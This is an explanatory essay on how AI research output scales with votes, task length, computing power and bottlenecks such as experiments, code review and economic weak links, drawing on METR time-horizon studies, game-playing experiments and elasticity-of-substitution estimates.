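The number of votes needed at each step rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, a 95% chance of completing a million steps requires a lead of three votes, and a billion steps require a lead of four. A project a thousand times as long therefore needs about 1,333 times as many votes in total. The elasticity of project length with respect to votes is about 0.96, close to constant returns, with no change in the model's own ability.

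Meyerson and colleagues achieved this on a problem that divides unusually well. They supplied the strategy, and each move depends only on the current position. They accept that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a known plan. Few research projects come with a list of a million small steps, and Yudkowsky's objection to splitting up insights applies to the projects that don't. Meyerson and colleagues did have some early success with agents that worked out for themselves how to divide up long multiplications.

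### METR's time horizons

Most real projects have no natural number of steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave AI agents the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length reflects the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

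METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By 2025 the longest was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used the new figures to calculate that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tadepalli uses this trend in a model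 of whether AI research can accelerate itself.

We can't infer *a* from the growth either, because developers increased computing power and improved their methods over the same years. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated success rate falls to 50% at a length where there is little or no data, so the result depends largely on the shape of curve that METR assumes. Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them is expensive because it means paying skilled people to work on each one for days or weeks.

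METR published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, with estimates of how long people would need to finish them. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

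The length of a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

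The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

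### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length, but not why. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. This is Sinha and colleagues' formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four.

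The constant-rate model predicts that the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time is 0.32 times as long as the longest it can complete 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that his curve fitted the AI results about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

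A constant failure rate fitted people less well. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate implies they would complete about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they actually completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the average might combine people of very different ability.

Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

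0.5^((t/T)^κ)

T is the 50% horizon. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, he found 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this evidence and dropped his assumption of a constant rate.

The table shows what each value implies for a worker with a 50% horizon of one hour.

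| | Constant rate (κ = 1) | AI model (κ = 0.6) | Person (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The 0.04-second figure is absurd, which suggests the curve is unreliable at very high success rates. METR's curve fits the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Many practical uses need 99% reliability, and METR says measuring it would require many more short tasks.

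Returns to capacity depend on why the failure rate falls as work proceeds. Agents may become less likely to fail as they go, perhaps because they have understood the problem. In that case, halving the failure rate at every moment makes the horizon 3.2 times as long when κ is 0.6, and the value of *a* above which returns increase is 0.6 instead of 1. But some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Agents still working after several hours would then mostly be on the safer tasks, so the average failure rate would fall even if the rate for each task were constant. Halving every task's rate would only double the horizon in this case.

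METR's results suggest that differences between tasks explain at least part of the pattern. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, it would have succeeded about half the time at nearly all of these tasks.

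### Time horizons at work

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimates for 2026 of how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human help.

| Human working time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate less than it would have if agents failed at a constant rate throughout the task. A constant failure rate would have cut a 46% success rate to about 21%. However, researchers may give agents only the long tasks that seem suitable, which could explain some of the difference.

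These figures imply a 50% horizon of less than about three hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real work that AI can finish, and that the gap is growing. Real research has less definite goals than the computer-scored tasks that benchmarks favour.

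Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project might finish the same work much sooner. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it, which supports Naam's argument.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust is a much longer task than any of METR's original ones. In a project reported in July 2026, about 50 AI agent workflows did it in 11 days. The port involved 535,496 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 a day.

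Bun's developers had already decided what the program should do, how to divide it into parts and how those parts should work together, so the agents did not have to design it. An agent converting one part could consult the original code instead of asking the other agents what they intended. Much of the work was therefore closer to many short tasks than to one long one, although the converted parts still had to work together.

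Bun's existing tests also gave the agents a way to find mistakes. Because the tests check how the program behaves, the agents could use them on the new version too. Rust's compiler rejects many common memory errors. An agent could make a mistake, see a test fail and try again, whereas in Sinha and colleagues' formula a single mistake ends the project.

But tests find only the faults they cover. If one undetected fault remained in every 10,000 lines, the finished program would contain about 54.

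## How much does performance rise with computing power?

With more computing power, an AI system can consider more options, look further ahead or work on a problem for longer. How much this helps depends on how quickly the computation needed grows as problems get larger.

### Why search gets expensive

Suppose a program finds the best settings for n on/off switches by trying every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so one more switch doubles the work, and a computer with twice the power can handle only one more switch in the same time. If the work grew as n³ instead, twice the power would let it handle about 26% more switches, because 1.26 cubed is about 2.

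The table starts from a computer that can just manage a problem of size 50.

| Work grows as | Twice the power | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 50,000 | 50 million |
| n³ | 63 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2^n | 51 | 60 | 70 |

If the work needed to solve a problem of size n grows as n³, a 1% increase in computing power raises the largest solvable size by about 0.33%. If the work grows as 2^n, the same increase raises it by only about 0.03% at size 50, and by even less at larger sizes.

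*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives examples of both patterns. Doubling the resolution of a weather model in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. A chess program that faces ten possible moves at every turn must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead, and a million to look six ahead.

### Better methods and approximate answers

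A better method can make the work grow more slowly. If the chess program could rule out seven of the ten moves at each turn, it could look 12 turns ahead instead of six by examining a million positions. The work of looking n turns ahead would still grow exponentially, but as 3^n instead of 10^n.

In the 1990s, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by evaluating 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a later test showing that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994.

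Accepting an approximate answer can save even more computation. A driver can make 50 deliveries in about 3 × 10^64 orders, but a route slightly longer than the shortest is good enough. Similarly, a protein of moderate size might fold into any of 10^300 shapes, far too many to check, but programs trained on known proteins can predict the shapes of new ones well.

Worst-case complexity is the work needed to solve a problem's hardest cases, usually exactly. It matters greatly for codebreaking, because code designers choose problems with no known shortcut. For most research problems, it does not determine how much extra computing power would help, because researchers may never face the hardest cases or need an exact answer.

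### Records from five fields

To see what more computing had achieved in practice, Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance associated with ten times as much computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change with ten times the computing | Variation explained |
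|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | −0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real shape, from 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

In all five fields, each roughly equal gain in performance required multiplying computing power by the same factor. For example, the average error in the US weather agency's temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017.

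The evidence is weakest for protein folding and oil. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four companies but found usable data only for BP. They also had to separate the benefit of computing from the loss of easy drilling sites. They estimated that the loss of sites subtracted 14 percentage points a year, while the 70% annual growth in BP's computing power added about ten. Both trends were steady over the same years, so their effects are hard to tell apart and neither estimate is very reliable.

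A related problem in the other fields is that algorithms and data improved over the same decades as computers, so the fitted lines may overstate the effect of computing. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have tested this effect directly. The weather agency, for instance, can run a forecast calculation for two hours instead of one to see whether a faster computer would improve the forecast. Such tests show that computing helps, but the slopes in the table come from the historical records. There is a separate check for chess, where Deep Blue's designers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points.

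### How severe are the diminishing returns?

Thompson and colleagues also calculated elasticities, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. For example, ten times the computing power cuts the error in three-day weather forecasts by about 8%.

They give an elasticity of 0.05 for chess and Go, which is misleading because the Elo scale is already logarithmic and has an arbitrary zero. A 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in playing strength, so 242 points multiply strength by about four. The elasticity of playing strength is therefore about 0.6, which means returns still diminish, but far less steeply than 0.05 suggests.

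### Experiments with board games

An experimenter can avoid the problems of historical records by training the same kind of program with different amounts of computing power. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones did this with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself.

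Once a program played better than random, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points until the program approached perfect play. This implies that the elasticity of playing strength with respect to training is 1.25, so returns are increasing. A program with twice as much training as its opponent would win about 70% of games.

Jones compares the result to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as an opponent wins two-thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses the same kind of benchmark, in which independent attempts gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing. A tenfold increase added more than 400 points for training in Hex, but less in the chess and Go records.

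The exact figure for Hex is unlikely to apply to every game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) derived an elasticity of roughly 1.3 from the Hex data but found a different value for Connect Four and Pentago. The paper suggests that the type of game or the network design may explain the difference.

Jones also varied the problem size and found that each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. This growth is exponential, but far slower than the growth in the number of possible positions. If every cell can be empty or hold either player's piece, going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board multiplies the number of arrangements by about 129 million. The networks must have learned patterns that apply to many positions at once.

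### Training or search

A game program can use computing power while it learns or while it chooses a move. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the program for all of them.

Whether extra training or extra search takes less computation therefore depends on how often people use the program. Suppose training takes a million times as much computation as the search for one move. Ten times the training adds as much computation as nine million searches, and then saves fourteen-fifteenths of a search on each move. The extra training reduces total computation only after about 9.6 million moves. For a problem that someone needs to solve only once, more search takes much less computation.

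Jones found that each trained program's performance followed an S-curve as search increased, so the gains from more search eventually shrank. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to part of Jones's data and accurately predicted the results of longer searches.

### Longer runs by AI agents

AI agents can also use more computing power by working on a task for longer. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 tasks, such as speeding up software and completing mathematical proofs. The tasks fell into ten categories, and the study tested four or five of the models in each. An automatic check scored the agents' work, and the study recorded the best score so far at regular intervals.

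Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 between the end of the first interval and the end of the last. Over the same period, the share of models that improved on a task during an interval fell from 83% to 48%.

However, the intervals were equal in hours, not in proportion to the time already spent. In six of the categories, the first interval doubled the working time, from two hours to four, while the last added only a fifth, from ten hours to 12. In the other four, the first interval ran from 20% to 40% of the time allowed, and the last from 80% to 100%. If 83% of models improve with each doubling of time, and equal proportional increases are equally likely to help, about 40% should improve in the last interval. The actual figure was higher, so the fall is not evidence that doubling the time had become less likely to help.

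Zheng and colleagues describe average scores with a curve based on odds. The odds for a score are the points gained divided by the points still missing, so a score of 75 has odds of 3. If t₀ is the time of the first measurement, their formula is

odds at time t = odds at time t₀ × (t/t₀)^κ

Each doubling of time multiplies the odds by 2^κ, where κ depends on the model and the category. The overall averages imply a factor of roughly 1.2 per doubling. The table shows what that factor would mean at different starting scores.

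| Starting score | After one doubling | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 24.6 |
| 50 | 54.5 | 86.1 |
| 95 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

A doubling adds the most points when the score is near 50. In that range the curve is almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of time, much like the lines Thompson and colleagues fitted. It diverges from a straight line only when scores are close to zero or the maximum.

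The ten-doubling column goes far beyond the evidence. Zheng and colleagues fitted their curve to the first eight hours, or 60% of the time allowed, and used it to predict the rest, which was less than one further doubling. Their predictions were off by about 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points if they had assumed that scores would stop rising. Hours are also only a rough measure of computing, because an agent may spend some of that time waiting for a program to finish. *EdgeBench* (2026), which supplied the data for six of the ten categories, distinguishes the time an agent spends acting and receiving feedback from the computing it uses to produce answers.

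Average curves can also hide large differences between models. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores, but the gap between them grew as they kept working. Zheng and colleagues used such differences to decide when an agent should stop. Applied to past runs, their rule saved about a third of the time and lowered the final score by only 2.4% or 3.3%, depending on the benchmark.

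### Spending more on unsolved mathematics

Unsolved problems are a more direct test of whether computing power can produce discoveries. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose at the request of the research organisation Epoch AI. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised all of them, and a solution to any one would merit a paper in a leading journal. AI models must write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

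Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, usually with larger budgets. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, while all attempts combined cost over $220,000 and solved five problems. Spending thus rose elevenfold and the number of problems solved rose 2.5-fold, an elasticity of about 0.38.

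This is not a reliable estimate of the returns to computing, because Epoch AI also changed how the agent worked and tried some problems more often than others. The next table shows how uneven the results were.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
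| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

If Astra had been equally likely to solve every problem in the table, it would have solved about 13 problems instead of five at the same overall success rate. Repeated attempts therefore helped with only a few problems.

The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost less than $1,600 in total. Most of the $220,000 went to problems that Astra did not solve, or to solving the same five again. Anyone who could predict which problems a model could solve would get far better returns from the same amount of computing.

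A pricing error allows a slightly cleaner comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when the benchmark began, so Epoch AI estimated them, at about half the real price. Unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545–572 each instead of the intended $300. In that run Astra also solved problem 1, for $405, which did not count towards its official score. Nearly doubling the limit thus raised the number solved from two to three, but Astra had only one attempt per problem, and one extra problem is too few to fit a curve.

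The benchmark may also understate how much mathematics an agent can do on a given budget, because the agent may find an argument but run out of money before it can express it in Lean. An earlier AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

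### When does a small gain open a new class of problem?

How many more problems extra computing can solve depends on how their difficulty is distributed. Suppose 1,000 problems cost between one dollar and $10 billion each to solve, with 100 in each tenfold range of cost. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget then makes 100 more solvable, which is another way that exponential growth in computing can produce steady gains. If 500 of the problems instead cost between $1,000 and $2,000 each, doubling a budget of $1,000 would make all 500 solvable.

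The mathematician Terence Tao says Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. In January 2026, he estimated that AI could solve 1–2% of the open ones with little human help (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*). By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 harder problems as solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The list does not give the cost of OpenAI's solutions, so it cannot show whether the increase came from better models or more spending.

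*But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, raised the same question about the 18-page disproof. OpenAI had used an unreleased model, but a mathematician reportedly reproduced the result with a model that was already commercially available. The essay argues that a new proof is evidence of a more capable model only if earlier models fail on the same problem. Epoch AI's first run made that comparison under equal limits, and only Astra succeeded.

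A small gain is more valuable when one success is enough and is easy to recognise. An assistant that answers everyday questions would be useless if it scored 3%, but in unsolved mathematics that score means two new theorems that a computer has checked. Without such a check, extra computing may only make a wrong answer more expensive. Scientific American reports that groups of language models working together on research mathematics sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges and still gave a wrong answer.

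More computing power can also make a new method practical. In the late 1970s, oil companies lacked the computing power to model underground rock fully in three dimensions, so they worked from two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional models became practical in 1982. Thompson and colleagues report that about 70% of wells succeed with them, compared with 30–35% without. Weather forecasters hope for a similar change from models with a resolution of one kilometre, which would represent mountain ranges much better but need about 2,000 times as much computing power. If the historical trend held, that increase would reduce the error in three-day forecasts by about 1.1°F, but the trend cannot be used to predict the gain from representing mountains properly for the first time.

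## Where do experiments, data and other inputs limit the value of more thinking?

If a chemistry department hired a hundred times as many chemists but bought no equipment, most of them would be waiting for a free bench. They could still help by choosing experiments more carefully and replacing some experiments with calculations. How much more the department would discover depends on how well thinking can replace laboratory work.

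Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If laboratory work becomes 1% more expensive relative to thinking, a department that wants the cheapest mix will use about σ per cent less of it for each hour of thought. A standard formula for combining the two inputs is

output = (½ T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where T is the amount of thinking, L is laboratory capacity, and both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of T × L. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is. The table shows how output changes when thinking grows and laboratory capacity does not.

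| σ | Ten times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times the output | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, more thinking can raise output only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the formula matches Amdahl's law, with laboratory work in place of the serial steps. When σ is 1 or more, output keeps rising with more thinking. But a value just below 1 differs little in practice from 1, because the ceiling is so high that even 10,000 times as much thinking comes nowhere near it.

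### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks what would become scarce if intelligence were plentiful. Amodei, who is chief executive of Anthropic, compares the problem to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of an AI model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects five things to limit what they could do:

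- The outside world runs at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
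- Physical laws rule some things out, such as travelling faster than light.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of how human procedures can slow progress. US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice. The paper predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

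Better thinking can reduce the data a trial needs without shortening the trial. Suppose a drug lowers the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 9%. A trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Now suppose the drug helps only one patient in five, whose risk falls from 10% to 5%, and a researcher finds a blood test that identifies these patients. A trial of only these patients would need about 430 in each group, but it would still take five years.

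### Getting round the limits

Amodei argues that many of these limits weaken over time, though physical laws do not. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, design a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. In economic terms, he expects σ to be higher over decades than over months.

He is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make them, many do not depend on one another, and they often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could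 use it to edit genes.

These reasons support high returns to intelligence, but not conclusively. The Matthew effect could explain why a few people make many discoveries. Experiments also caused part of the delay with CRISPR, since biologists did not show until 2007 that it protects bacteria against viruses. And discoveries still have to go through trials to become treatments. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between discoveries and trial capacity is 0.5, the two are equally important, and trial capacity stays fixed, then ten times as many discoveries lead to only 1.8 times as many treatments.

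Some readers thought Amodei took the limits too seriously. In *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that far more thinking than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic would reveal no way to speed up or avoid most of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls a limit permanent, but it does not show that a way around the limit exists or how long it would take to find.

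### Predicting chaotic systems

The mathematics of chaotic systems gives us reason to expect that more thinking will eventually stop helping us predict them. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, which involves predicting the paths of three objects that pull on one another by gravity. He expects even a very powerful AI could generally predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

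In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting position grows exponentially. If errors double every *d* days, a starting error *e* reaches the largest tolerable error *E* after

d × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose errors double every two days, and the starting measurements are a thousand times as precise as the forecast needs to be. The forecast is then useful for about 20 days. Making the measurements a thousand times more precise adds another 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds 20 more.

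The amount of thinking does not appear in this formula. A perfect model on an unlimited computer would fail after the same 20 days because it lacks information about the starting position. Real forecasts usually fail earlier because their models are imperfect, so better thinking can still improve them up to this limit, allowing gains like those in the US weather agency's records.

The limit applies to detailed predictions, which many goals do not require. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but an architect can still put a roof on a stadium. A pilot can correct for each gust of turbulence as it comes, without having predicted it.

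### Can AI researchers do without more computing power?

Computing power is the main laboratory equipment in AI research, so σ determines whether a large supply of AI researchers would soon run short of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

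They assumed that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wants to do. It follows that

ln(computing per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + a constant

If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2. Computing did become much cheaper, and the firms used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean researchers can replace computing fairly easily.

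But research on larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second model that replaces raw computing with the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

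The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose, for example, that a firm's staff grows 2.5-fold while its research computing and its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold, and computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages.

| | Counting raw computing | Counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in amount per employee | 400 times as much | 0.4 times as many |
| Change in price relative to wages | A tenth | 100 times |
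| Implied σ | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The firm has 1,000 times as much computing, but each full-size experiment also needs 1,000 times as much, so it can run no more of them than before. If the data count computing, the firm appears to have replaced researchers with cheap computing, but if they count full-size experiments, it appears to have kept paying for experiments as they became much more expensive.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate near zero badly wrong.

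They also point out a problem with the high estimate. If raw computing were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. This is a weak test, though, because their figures for research computing are simply a third of their figures for training. Calculating the price of computing another way lowered the high estimate to 0.89, below 1. Even then, if the two inputs were equally important, a hundredfold increase in researchers would raise research output about sevenfold.

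The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. All four firms were also growing quickly, so other changes may explain why their use of computing rose.

### An experiment that could decide

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A trial could assign teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of computing, then measure how much each team improves the same AI system. The teams' resources would have to differ greatly to show how easily researchers can substitute for computing, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the two inputs are equally important, doubling the researchers alone multiplies output by 1.25 when σ is 0.3 and by 1.46 when σ is 2, and chance could easily hide that difference. Ten times as many researchers would multiply output by 1.34 when σ is 0.3 and by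 4.3 when σ is 2.

Some teams should get more of both inputs, to distinguish the effects of a computing shortage from those of duplicated work. Others should get the same total computing as their rivals, but with a cap on the size of each experiment. If the capped teams did just as well, full-size experiments would not be the bottleneck. Using AI agents as the researchers, as in the test Trammell proposed, would make the trial much cheaper.

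How much experiments limit research could also change as researchers improve. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, a firm can run a thousand useful experiments for the price of one at full size. In Douglas's experience, results often do not carry over. Researchers who could predict which ones will would, in effect, have more experiments.

### What happens when writing code gets faster

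Software companies already show what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes that a programmer submits for approval).

The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

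| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human review rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Careful human review thus remained scarce, and the company kept up by accepting more code without it.

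Whether this removed the bottleneck or only hid it depends on the code's quality. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and would not show whether the code became harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. In code from before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

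*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute among programmers over code review. Some see review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, and the company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to AI agents. Others insist that people must stay accountable at every step. If they are right, writing code faster will help only to the extent that reviewers can keep up.

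The bottleneck can also lie outside the company. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not.

| Stage | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity (commits) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

From this pattern they estimate that σ between AI and human effort is 0.25. They also examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so more releases might not increase total use either. These results describe the first years of the tools, and companies may still find better ways to organise testing and release. In He and colleagues' study, developers' gains kept growing for at least nine months after they started using AI.

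### Weak links in a whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an entire economy. In its model, output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the scarcest tasks, called "weak links", hold back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which one to invert.

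Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share *s* of national income, and nothing else changes. If σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
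| Software | 2% | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
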